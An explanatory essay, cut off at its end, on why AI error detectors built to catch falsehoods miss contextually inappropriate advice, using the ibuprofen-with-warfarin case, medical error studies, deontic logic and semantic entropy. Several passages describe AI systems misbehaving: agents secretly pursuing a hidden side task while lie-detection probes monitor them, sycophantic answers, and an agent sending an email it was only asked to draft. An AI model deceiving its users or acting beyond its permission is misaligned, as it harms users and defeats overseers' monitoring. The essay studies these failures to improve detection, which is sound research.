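# Contextual inappropriateness versus falsehood as targets for AI error detection

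## What a contextually inappropriate recommendation is

A contextually inappropriate recommendation is advice that is sound in general but wrong for the particular situation. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give such advice on health, law and many other subjects. When these models work as agents, carrying out tasks through software tools, their actions can have the same defect. For example, an agent might delete old log files, which is normally good practice, when the company has to keep them for a lawsuit.

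Contextual inappropriateness differs from falsehood. A false statement does not match the facts, whoever hears it. Most methods for catching AI errors look for falsehoods. In medicine, for instance, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that earlier research on hallucinations (content that a model makes up) mostly defined them as incorrect facts or claims that a reference text does not support.

"Ibuprofen relieves knee pain" is true, and ibuprofen is a reasonable recommendation for many adults with a sore knee, but it can cause severe bleeding in someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* explains that NSAIDs raise the risk of severe bleeding because they can keep blood platelets from clumping, they damage the lining of the gut, and they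 increase sensitivity to warfarin. *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions* puts the risk of bleeding in the gut at nearly twice that of warfarin alone. A Danish study of 51,794 patients on various anticoagulants, summarized in *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, found about the same increase, and a similar one for bleeding inside the skull. Up to 24% of people on warfarin have also received a prescription for an NSAID, and anyone can buy ibuprofen without one.

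The case is the particular situation, including facts about it that nobody has mentioned. The deciding fact is the one that makes a generally good recommendation wrong in that case. Here it is the warfarin, which makes recommending ibuprofen to this person a contextual error. Learning about the warfarin doesn't change the truth of the sentence about ibuprofen and knee pain.

### A definition, with numbers

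Write U(a) for the value of the outcome when a person follows option a, and E for an average over people. A recommendation a is a contextual error in a case with facts c when two conditions hold:

- Over a reference population, a does at least as well on average as every alternative b: E[U(a)] ≥ E[U(b)].
- Given the facts of the case, some available alternative does better: E[U(a) | c] < E[U(b) | c].

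The "| c" restricts the average to people for whom c is true. The first condition separates contextual errors from plain bad advice, because a remedy that helps nobody doesn't meet it. When the alternative is no treatment, the second condition matches what *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) calls interventionist harm, which is useful in practice because experiments can measure everything in its definition.

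Suppose a drug helps 90 of every 100 people by 1 unit of health and harms the other 10 by 5 units. Treating all 100 produces a net gain of 90 × 1 − 10 × 5 = 40 units, an average of 0.4 per person, compared with zero for treating no one. So "take the drug" is good advice for a patient when the doctor doesn't know which group they belong to, but bad advice for a patient the doctor knows is among the 10, because the drug would harm them by 5 units.

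The doctor does not need to be certain of harm to withhold the drug, either. If p is the chance that the drug would harm this patient, the expected result is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 5, or 1 − 6p, which is negative when p is above one in six. For a patient the doctor knows nothing about, p is 10%. A hint that raises it to 17% is therefore enough to overturn the recommendation, even though the patient would still probably benefit. A doctor who could identify the ten patients the drug harms would treat only the other ninety, raising the average gain per person from 0.4 to 0.9. A question that settles the matter is therefore worth asking whenever the burden of asking it is less than half a unit.

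However much information c includes, a decision about an individual can differ from a decision about the sub-population that resembles the individual, a distinction Mueller and Pearl (2022) draw in *Personalized Decision Making*. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) gives the example of a drug that, among people with the same recorded features, helps 80% by one unit and harms 20% by one unit. The average effect for that group is +0.6, even though the drug leaves a fifth of the group worse off.

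Averages can leave it unclear how many people a treatment harms. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) cites a lung cancer trial in which severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients who received pembrolizumab plus chemotherapy and 65.8% of the placebo group. Taken at face value, these rates mean the added drug could have caused a severe event in as few as 1.4% of patients (the difference between the groups) or as many as 34.2% (everyone who would have avoided one on placebo). The higher figure is possible because the drug could also have prevented events in other patients.

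The definition therefore has to depend on facts that hold when someone gives the advice and that affect how it will turn out. One such fact is that the patient is known to belong to a group that the drug harms. A bad result alone is weaker evidence that the advice was inappropriate, because it may be due to chance or to a deciding fact that nobody could have found.

### Where the idea comes from

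The term "contextual error" comes from medicine, mostly from the work of Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, with Alan Schwartz and other colleagues. The Hospitalist's *Patients' Circumstances Count in Care Planning* (2008) recounts the case Weiner regards as seminal. In 2002 a woman who qualified for weight-loss surgery remarked that she looked forward to taking better care of her son afterwards. Weiner thought the remark odd and asked about it. Her son was in his twenties and had a fatal disease, and she was his only carer. She had not grasped that the operation would leave her unable to do anything for 40 days, and she cancelled it. *Contextualizing medical decisions to individualize care* (2004) later used "contextual error" to mean a failure to consider such circumstances that compromises a patient's care.

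A later example shows why ordinary quality control misses these errors. Weiner (2021), in *Contextualizing care*, describes "Ms. Davis", a patient whose diabetes was no longer under control. Her doctor raised her insulin dose and referred her for dietary advice, as research supports, and the visit note passed a random quality audit, but her blood sugar kept rising. A second doctor asked why she was having trouble and learned that her partner of 30 years had suffered a stroke and that she was depressed, consumed with looking after him, and no longer taking her medication consistently. More insulin was not the solution, although, as Weiner points out, the first plan misjudged neither her clinical state nor the evidence.

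Weiner and Schwartz then had to show that doctors make such errors separately from biomedical ones, meaning errors about the disease and its treatment. In *Evaluating Physician Performance at Individualizing Care*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2007) wrote three cases with four versions each. One version was straightforward, and the other three contained biomedical information, contextual information, or both, that a sound plan had to take into account. In the final round of validation, every physician who received a contextual version proposed a different plan from those who received the straightforward one, which is good evidence that the planted facts decided the case. The team then tried the cases on 54 internal medicine residents. *Defining and Exposing Contextual Errors in Medical Decision Making*, a conference abstract on the pilot by Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, reports that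 57% made biomedical errors and 60% made contextual ones. Every biomedical error came from failing to obtain a critical piece of information, but in 56% of the contextual errors, the doctor had obtained the information and failed to use it.

In the larger study that followed, the researchers sent actors posing as patients to 100 experienced primary care doctors around Chicago and Milwaukee, who had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010) reports error-free plans of care in 73% of the uncomplicated visits, 22% of the contextually complicated visits, and 9% of the visits with both a contextual and a biomedical complication. In UIC's podcast about the study, *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, Weiner puts the figure for biomedical complications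 alone at roughly 38% and adds that time spent with the patient made no difference to whether doctors got the contextual cases right.

If the two complications affected doctors' performance independently, about 11% of the doubly complicated visits would go well (0.38 × 0.22 ÷ 0.73), which is close to the 9% observed. That is consistent with two distinct skills, though far from proving them. The 22% describes only how doctors perform when a visit contains a deciding contextual fact, because every contextual script included one. Across ordinary medical encounters, Weiner puts the rate of contextual errors at about 15%.

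*Content Coding for Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Kelly and colleagues, 2014) uses "context" more narrowly than the definition above. It limits the term to what a patient expresses "outside of the boundaries" of the skin: money, transport, caring duties, beliefs, and the ability to manage one's own treatment. A warfarin prescription would count as biomedical rather than contextual. This distinction makes sense for training doctors, whose schooling covers drug interactions far better than lost insurance. It matters less for a language model, because overlooking the warfarin and overlooking the lost insurance are the same kind of failure. In both, the model applies a true generalization to a case where some further fact defeats it.

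Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), who brought the term to medical AI, use it in the wider sense. *One Patient, Many Contexts* attributes contextual errors to models that learn from one hospital or population and then serve another, and to training material, such as general literature and exam-style questions, that lacks the complexity of real care. In one vignette, an emergency patient never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. A reminder to book the appointment, the obvious response, is useless to someone who lives far from the clinic and has no transport or childcare. *Nature Medicine* published the article in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, which defines contextual errors as outputs that "appear plausible but miss critical patient or situational information". The article envisions models that adjust their reasoning to the setting without retraining,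 but does not explain how to catch contextual errors until such models exist.

### Where the deciding fact lies

An error detector is any method that scores how likely a model's output is to be wrong. What it needs to catch these errors depends on where to find the fact that determines whether the output is wrong.

Sometimes the prompt states the fact that makes a recommendation inappropriate. The user writes "I'm on warfarin and my knee hurts", and the model recommends ibuprofen. This kind of error also occurs with real patient records. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the coded health records of patients in north-west England and asked it to find medication problems. Failures of contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors six to one. To catch such errors, a detector has to take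 in the prompt and the recommendation together and check whether anything in the prompt makes the recommendation inappropriate. The relevant line may be one among hundreds.

Cases are more awkward when nobody has stated the deciding fact but someone could get it by asking or checking. In *What's Up, Doc?*, an analysis of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) point out that patients leave things out because they do not know what matters. One user asked how to bring down a lab value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. More than half of the conversations had only one turn, so those users could not add such a fact later. Monica Agrawal, who worked on that analysis, studies answers that Spivey (2026) describes in *AI Health Faculty Affiliate Monica Agrawal’s Work on Chatbot Safety* as "technically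 correct but medically inappropriate because they lack context".

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models assessed medical scenarios accurately when researchers gave them the full text. When laypeople acted out the same scenarios with the same models, performance fell by more than half, to the level of people who used no model.

A detector has to notice here that the recommendation depends on something the model hasn't asked about, because nothing in the answer conflicts with the prompt. That means flagging advice that would be fine for most people who might have typed the same words. The model can usually fix the problem easily, either by asking "Do you take a blood thinner?" or by stating the condition with the advice so that the user, who knows the answer, can apply it.

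Some deciding facts are unavailable when the advice is due. There may be no test for whatever distinguishes the ten patients in a hundred, or the fact may have been lost from the only record anyone has. Normand and colleagues had a version of this problem because their records contained codes but no free-text notes. Medication changes over the next three months were practically as common after reviews coded as finding a problem (30.8%) as after reviews coded as finding none (30.2%), so the codes barely tracked whatever prompted those changes. In such cases a detector can at most estimate p, the chance that this person is one of the exceptions. That estimate can then be compared with the probability at which the advice stops being worth the risk, which was one in six in the drug example.

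### Matched pairs and the blind detector

Some detectors use only the text of the answer, while others compare several answers to the same prompt. Others use the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes text. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as truth, from those numbers.

The usual measure for all of these detectors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a random wrong output a higher score than a random right one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

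Testing whether a detector responds to context requires matched pairs of test items that differ in only one detail, which makes the output right in one item and wrong in the other. For example, both items might have a user with knee pain and the output "take ibuprofen", but the user takes warfarin in the first item and no medication in the second.

A detector whose only input is the recommendation gives both members of the pair the same score, because both contain the same recommendation. Over a test set of such pairs, its AUROC is exactly 0.5. AUROC is the fraction of comparisons between a wrong output and a right one in which the wrong output scores higher, with ties counted as half. With n pairs there are n² comparisons. In n of these, both outputs come from the same pair and tie, which adds n/2 to the total. The rest can be grouped in twos by matching the comparison of wrong i with right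 j to the comparison of wrong j with right i. If the detector scores one recommendation higher than the other, one of these comparisons counts as 1 and the other as 0. If the recommendations tie, each comparison counts as half. Each group therefore adds 1, and the total is n²/2 out of n².

Two pairs are enough to check this by hand. Suppose the detector gives "take ibuprofen" 0.7 both times it appears and "raise the insulin dose" 0.2 both times. Of the four comparisons, it gets one right, gets one wrong and ties on two. Counting each tie as half, it scores 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Better training cannot help, because the result is the same whatever scores the detector gives the two recommendations. Random noise in the scores would move the result away from 0.5 only by chance.

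On an ordinary test set, the same detector can look good. Imagine 100 recommendations of ibuprofen, of which 10 are wrong for the patient, and 100 of a gentler remedy, of which 1 is wrong. A detector that scores every mention of ibuprofen higher reaches an AUROC of about 0.72 without any information about any patient. It has learned which advice is risky on average, which is useful, but it gives the same warning to a patient on warfarin and a patient taking no medication. Matched pairs remove this advantage, provided the recommendations are identical. If the model writes "despite your blood thinner" in one of them, the text reveals information about the patient.

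Giving the detector the whole prompt raises its best possible performance but doesn't guarantee any improvement. Even with "warfarin" in its input, a detector could score only whether ibuprofen relieves knee pain, which is true in both items, and so give them the same score again. (Arguably, "you should take ibuprofen" is itself false when the listener takes warfarin, in which case a truth detector might be able to detect the error.) Hidden states are more promising than the bare recommendation in one respect, because the model computes them after processing the prompt and they can carry information about the case. Whether a given probe picks up that information has to be tested.

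The proof also applies to detectors that read the prompt if the user never mentions the warfarin. The two members of the pair then have identical prompts as well as identical answers, so every method confined to the conversation scores 0.5, even one that uses the model's hidden states. Weiner's actors presented doctors with the same problem. In the asthma script, as he describes it in the podcast, the patient always remarked, "Boy, it's been tough since I lost my job." Doctors who followed this up learned in one version that the patient was on his wife's insurance, so a stronger prescription was the right plan. In the other, they learned that he was stretching out his inhaler because he could not afford it, so he needed a cheaper one. Doctors who let the remark pass could not tell the two patients apart. For facts like these, a test has to score whether the doctor or the model asks.

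## Whether inappropriate advice is also a false statement

"You should take ibuprofen" looks false when the listener takes warfarin. If it is false, a method that catches false statements ought to catch it, and contextual errors need no detector of their own. The argument runs as follows:

1. To recommend something to a person is to assert that it is right for that person.
2. If the recommendation is inappropriate, that assertion is false.
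3. A working truthfulness method flags false assertions.

So truthfulness methods already cover inappropriate advice. This conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to treat inappropriateness and falsehood as separate kinds of error has to reject at least one premise.

### Commands and tool calls

Much advice comes as a command, such as "Take ibuprofen", and commands are neither true nor false. The same is true of the instruction an agent sends to a computer to delete a folder of log files, so a lie detector has no claim to check in either case. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to catch "knowing falsehoods". By their definition, the model's final response must contain an asserted statement that the model believes is false, so a deletion command alone does not qualify.

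People hold actions to much the same standards as speech. In *Logic and Conversation*, a founding work on how speakers convey more than they state, Grice (1975) compares talking with helping someone bake a cake. A baker who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt, and a baker who is still mixing the ingredients does not expect an oven cloth, though it might be welcome later. Handing over the oven cloth too early is inappropriate, but it is not a false statement.

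The reply is to identify or add a statement that can be true or false. An utterance's grammatical form often doesn't match its use. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question but works as a request. Similarly, "Take ibuprofen", in answer to "What should I take?", plausibly works as a claim that ibuprofen suits the person asking. An agent's tool call has no truth value, but an answer to a question about it can be true or false. Hollinsworth and colleagues add such a question after each tool call, for example "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the agent's answer and measure how differently the probe scores the two.

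The idea that recommending is asserting therefore holds in a weaker form. For any recommendation or action, one can write down the statement that it is right for the case and ask whether that is true. On one set of long simulated tasks, however, general questions set off false alarms, so the team asked specifically about "a hidden side task". Asking such a specific question requires knowing what kind of misfit to look for. The researchers had also instructed their misbehaving agents to pursue the side task, so the fact that made the action wrong was in the agents' input. An agent that has not been told about the lawsuit has no basis for saying that deleting the logs was a mistake.

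### The miners and the word "ought"

Whether inappropriate advice is false depends on what makes a sentence with "should" or "ought" true. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) presents the standard puzzle. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, A or B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other and drowns anyone inside it. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner dies.

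| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But they know for certain that this is not the best option given all the facts, because blocking the correct shaft would save everyone.

Advice can be false without being inappropriate, or inappropriate without being false, depending on what "ought" means. Objectivism holds that "ought" refers to the best option given all the facts, known and unknown. "You ought to block neither shaft" is then false, and a perfect truth detector would flag it even though it is the best advice that anyone in the rescuers' position could give. Subjectivism holds that "ought" refers to the best option given what the person acting knows. "You ought to take ibuprofen"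 can then be true of a patient who takes warfarin but has never heard that the two drugs interact, and the detector would miss this inappropriate advice.

An objectivist might appeal to probability, as G. E. Moore did when he held that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably the best option. Kolodny and MacFarlane counter with the example of a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Almost certainly no car is coming, so speeding through is almost certainly the best choice given all the facts, but the driver still ought not to do it.

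The miners case is a numerical example of the same point. If p is the chance that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10p of them on average, which is more than the nine saved by blocking neither only when p is above 90%. At 85%, "blocking A is the best option" is probably true and "blocking neither is the best option" is certainly false, but the rescuers should still block neither. A detector that estimated the probability of truth perfectly would rank these two options in the wrong order, because that probability doesn't include how much worse one mistake is than another.

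Subjectivism has trouble with advice. If an adviser who knows the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A," the adviser is disagreeing with them, not describing what their evidence supports. Giving "ought" two senses, one for all the facts and one for the rescuers' knowledge, doesn't help much, because some advice fits neither sense. In a variant of the case, an adviser knows how the water will flow but not where the miners are, and sees that blocking A will guarantee nine survivors.

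Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that "ought" sentences are true or false relative to a body of information. They also give up modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". If they kept it, "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" and the matching sentence about B would together prove that the rescuers ought to block one shaft or the other. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that we can solve the puzzle without giving up modus ponens. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, lists relativity to information and the rejection of modus ponens as separate features of Kolodny and MacFarlane's account. Only the relativity to information matters here.

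That relativity also provides the best defence of the claim that inappropriate advice is false, because the advice has a truth value again once somebody specifies the information it is relative to. "Given everything in this conversation, ibuprofen is right for this user" is false if the user has mentioned warfarin and may well be true if not. "Given everything in this user's medical record, ibuprofen is right" can be false whether or not the user has mentioned warfarin. The definition of a contextual error already specifies the information, since it compares average outcomes given the facts c. The claim can therefore be defended if whoever builds the detector decides which information counts.

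Social norms also make it hard to treat inappropriate advice as a false statement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. Norms are often arbitrary, change over time and differ between settings, so a remark that suits a comedy forum may be out of place on a company's technical-support forum. Some norms are explicit, like laws and proverbs. Others are implicit, like how close to stand in conversation, and nobody can put these into a standard form of words. If nobody can state the rule, it is hard to see what false claim a person makes by breaking it.

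People who cannot state a norm still agree on instances of it. "You are standing too close" can be true in a given community even if no one there could give the right distance in centimetres. Specifying the community, the time and the relevant information handles such cases. Disagreement within a community is harder to handle. Leibo and colleagues think that societies hold together through ways of settling conflicts rather than through a deep objective everybody shares. If a community is split over whether a chatbot should joke about death, there may be no fact for a truth detector to find. But then it is just as doubtful that the joke is inappropriate, so disagreement weakens the link between inappropriateness and falsehood less than it first seems to.

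### True rules that fail in an instance

Even if "you should take ibuprofen" is false for this person, the general rule behind it is sound. Ordinary logic has trouble with general rules that have exceptions. Reiter observes in *On Reasoning by Default* that much of what we know is "almost always" true. For example, birds fly, except for penguins, ostriches, fledglings and others. "All birds fly" is inconsistent with the existence of penguins. Adding "unless they are penguins, ostriches or …" removes the inconsistency but leaves a rule of little use, because nobody can conclude that a bird called Tweety flies without first proving that it is none of the exceptions.

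Reiter's solution is a kind of inference rule called a default. As Antoniou (1998), in *A tutorial on default reasoning*, explains, a default has a prerequisite, which must be known, a justification, which must be consistent with what is known, and a consequent, which one may then conclude. Written in the order prerequisite : justification / consequent, the ibuprofen rule is:

*sore knee : ibuprofen is safe / recommend ibuprofen*

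Add a strict rule that if a person takes warfarin, ibuprofen is not safe. The inference and its withdrawal then go like this:

1. The known fact is that the user has a sore knee, so the prerequisite holds. Nothing known implies that ibuprofen is unsafe, so the justification is consistent. Conclusion: recommend ibuprofen.
2. The user mentions warfarin. By the strict rule, ibuprofen is not safe.
3. The justification now contradicts what is known. The default no longer applies, and the conclusion has to go.

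None of the original facts turned out to be false, and the default is as good as it was before. In default logic, unlike ordinary logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion, which is why logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. Antoniou gives a similar example from German law, under which foreigners who commit crimes are usually expelled, with an exception for political refugees.

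A default is a rule that permits an inference, so it is neither true nor false. Advice can therefore be wrong even when every statement used to reach it is true. A model that recommends ibuprofen after reading that the user takes warfarin is using a default that no longer applies. The advice is also wrong for the user if the warfarin was never mentioned, but in that case the model has applied the default correctly.

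The weak point in that second situation is what Reiter calls the closed-world assumption, that anything one cannot derive from the available information is false. The assumption works for an airline schedule because the airline has listed all its flights. If the schedule shows no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, a traveller can conclude that there isn't one. But a chat message is not a complete list of the user's medications, so the absence of the word "warfarin" is only weak evidence that the user doesn't take it.

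### True statements that mislead

A chatbot can also avoid "should". If a user asks what to take for a sore knee, it might answer "Ibuprofen relieves knee pain", which is true. Grice explains why the user will still hear a recommendation. Conversation is normally cooperative, so hearers expect speakers to give as much information as needed, to avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. A general fact about ibuprofen would hardly be relevant unless ibuprofen suited this user, so the user infers that it does.

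Grice calls something conveyed in this way an implicature. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has stated only that the friend has not been to prison, and the hint that he might give in to temptation is an implicature. Grice adds that a speaker who quietly breaks one of the expectations is liable to mislead. When the user takes warfarin, the chatbot's statement about ibuprofen is true but its implicature is false.

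Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives an example from an American court case. An examiner asked a Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it suggested that he had never held personal Swiss accounts, when in fact he had.

Berger then tested truth probes on answers of this kind from three small open models. Probes trained on isolated true and false statements flagged 79–84% of lies but only 47–57% of misleading answers that were not false, along with 18–28% of honest answers. Probes trained on similar statements presented as replies to questions flagged 64–83% of the misleading answers and 5–19% of the honest ones.

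This result gives some support to the idea that truthfulness methods can extend to bad advice, but the test used only 97 questions, and some of the misleading options were evasions. For example, one reply to a question about what hippos eat described the prey of African predators. A probe might detect that kind of evasion without detecting any false implication, whereas "Ibuprofen relieves knee pain" answers the question directly and so contains no evasion to detect. True statements can also mislead language models that read them, which matters if one model is to check another's advice. *TruthTrap* (2026) found that factually correct but misleading hints lowered the accuracy of nine models by 25% on average.

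### What truthfulness methods look for

Researchers have built and tested most truthfulness methods on statements whose truth does not depend on the listener's circumstances, such as their medical history. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, for example, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train probes on statements about cities, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that one probe trained on such bare factual statements can struggle in chat settings.

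Newer work on lies has similar limits, which the researchers acknowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude misleading but true statements from their target. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, note that a lie detector "only scores assertions" and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, notes that the lies in the contest often rested on factual claims that a judge could check without understanding anyone's goals or intent. Lies that depended on judgment calls did not fit this pattern.

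One could reply that these points only describe what researchers have tried so far, and that they could train a probe on statements such as "ibuprofen is right for this user". Bao and colleagues report that probes trained on simple statements generalized to questions whose answers lay in a supplied passage, so the method is not limited to facts that a model memorized in training. Experiments are needed to determine how far probes can generalize.

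A harder problem is that a lie detector is meant to detect statements the model believes are false. Under the definition that Hollinsworth and colleagues use, even a true statement counts as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false. A model that has overlooked the warfarin is not lying when it tells the user that ibuprofen is a good choice, just as the doctor who raised Ms. Davis's insulin dose was sincere. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the ibuprofen advice.

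The claim that a working truthfulness method flags false assertions therefore holds only if the method checks assertions against the facts, including facts about the person. Such a method would catch contextual errors, but it would have to detect that the person takes warfarin, account for its interaction with ibuprofen, and weigh the risk of bleeding against the pain. Checking whether ibuprofen relieves knee pain requires none of that. Inappropriateness does reduce to falsehood in one sense, because inappropriate advice makes some statement about the case false, but a detector built for general facts may not help identify that statement as false.

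### Three standards of fit

The statement about the case also has to specify what "right" means. Kolodny and MacFarlane allow for moral, legal, prudential and role-based kinds of "ought", and leave it to the context to select one. For AI advice and actions, the useful distinction is between the outcome for the person, the rule that governs the case, and the permission that somebody gave. An action can pass two of these and fail the other:

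| Advice or action | Outcome for the person | Governing rule | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends ibuprofen to a user on warfarin who asked for advice | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| An agent, told to delete old logs, deletes some that the law requires the company to keep but nobody will ever need | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| An agent sends a good email that the user asked it only to draft | Passes | Passes | Fails |

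Outcomes vary in degree and probability, so the numerical definition of a contextual error fits them directly. For rules and permissions, a yes-or-no test replaces the comparison between averages. Rules often have exceptions, so a detector has to establish which rule applies and whether the action complies with it.

Permission depends on what someone with the authority to give it agreed to, and that person can withdraw it even if nothing else changes. An email that an agent sent without permission remains unauthorized even if the user is delighted that it went out. Permission also doesn't guarantee a good result. A patient on warfarin can authorize an assistant to order ibuprofen, even though taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding.

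A detector that tests for one standard can miss violations of another. The agent that deleted the logs broke the law, but it can truthfully answer "No" to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" because the user requested the deletion and the question is only about permission.

### Similar errors

Contextual errors overlap with several kinds of error that researchers already study, and the borderline cases help to show where each one ends.

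An omission leaves out something the user needed to know. It is also a contextual error if the missing information would overturn the recommendation rather than only add to it. If a chatbot recommends ibuprofen without mentioning that it should be taken with food, the recommendation still stands once somebody adds the missing advice. An answer that leaves out "unless you take a blood thinner" is harder to classify because it depends on the user. It is only an omission for a user who takes no medication, but it is also a contextual error for a user on warfarin, because the exception applies to them.

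Contradicting a source document is different again, although the terms are easy to confuse. Hollinsworth and colleagues use "contextual falsehood" for a statement that conflicts with a fact established earlier in the same text. If the medical record lists warfarin and the model writes "you take no blood thinners", that is a contextual falsehood. Suppose instead that the model writes "ibuprofen is safe with your current medicines". The sentence is false and the advice is a contextual error, but a checker that only compares the answer with the record would find no conflict, because the record lists the medicines but contains nothing about ibuprofen. Detecting the error also requires some knowledge of pharmacology.

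Some content is harmful to anyone who receives it, and harmful-content filters target it. Much other content is appropriate in some settings but not others. Leibo and colleagues point out that an assistant for writing fantasy games should be able to discuss violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. A harder example is a ten-year-old playing an adult-rated game on a parent's account. A gory scene is acceptable under the game's rating but is a contextual error here because of the player's age. A filter set to the game's rating would let the scene through.

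Sometimes the question itself contains the mistake. "Which antibiotic will clear up my cold fastest?" assumes that antibiotics work on colds, which is false for everyone, and a good answer corrects the assumption. Another user might write, "I'm not on any blood thinners, just Coumadin. Is ibuprofen OK?" Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin, a blood thinner, so the message contains both a false premise and the fact that refutes it and decides the answer. A model that accepts the premise and approves the ibuprofen accepts a false statement and also gives advice that is inappropriate for this user.

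Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, differs from the other errors because it is defined by why the model gave an answer. Whether it counts as lying is contested. When Hopkins and colleagues used a language model to judge suspected lies, it often did not classify sycophantic answers as lies. Sycophancy is also hard to separate from contextual error because a user's wishes are facts about the case. Suppose a user with a sore knee hates exercises and will not do them. Recommending a painkiller instead may be good judgment, because exercises that the user skips will not help. Telling the same user that painkillers strengthen the knee as well as exercise does would be sycophantic and false. The difference is whether the user's preference affects how well the treatment will work or only how much the user will like the answer.

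## What uncertainty estimates and repeated sampling detect

Many error detectors measure how sure a model is of its answer, without checking any facts, on the theory that a model's answers will vary when it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends one such method, semantic entropy, as a "safety gate" in clinical work. The method can detect contextual errors only if models are less sure of advice that doesn't fit the case.

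### Four ways to measure confidence

Token probability is the uncertainty measure that takes the least computation. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Long answers get small products whatever their quality, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The score still combines uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about wording. If a model is certain to recommend ibuprofen but equally likely to write "Take ibuprofen" or "Ibuprofen should help", each sentence gets a probability of one half.

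Another method, P(True), gives the model a question and its own answer, has the model judge whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability it assigns to "true" as the score. This method could be adapted to have the model judge whether the answer is right for this particular user. But a model that didn't account for the warfarin when it wrote the answer may make the same mistake when it checks.

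Self-consistency measures how often a model's answers agree when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. The answers can differ because models normally pick tokens partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling the amount of randomness. If eight of ten sampled answers agree, the self-consistency is 0.8.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on trivia, biology and arithmetic questions, measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings:

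1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model makes that judgment.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, either from the token probabilities of its answers or just from its share of the samples, and compute the entropy.

With P(Cᵢ | x) for the probability of group i given the prompt x, the formula is:

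SE(x) = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

Semantic entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with about 0.69 or 0.70 for P(True) and the other methods.

Farquhar and colleagues built the method to catch confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model might name the right target for a cancer drug on one try and a slightly different, wrong one on the next. They warn that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". This limit matters for contextually inappropriate answers, because a recommendation such as ibuprofen for a sore knee isn't arbitrary.

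### Ten answers about a sore knee

Suppose a user writes, "I'm on warfarin and my knee hurts. What should I take?" and all ten sampled answers recommend ibuprofen. The answers form one group with probability 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible score.

Now suppose seven of the ten answers recommend ibuprofen and three recommend paracetamol (acetaminophen), which doctors usually prefer for people on warfarin. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. A filter that blocks high-entropy answers would block this divided set and let the unanimous one through. The unanimous set is more dangerous, because every sample recommends the drug that could make this user bleed, while three of the ten divided samples avoid it.

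The score depends on how many of the samples take the warfarin into account:

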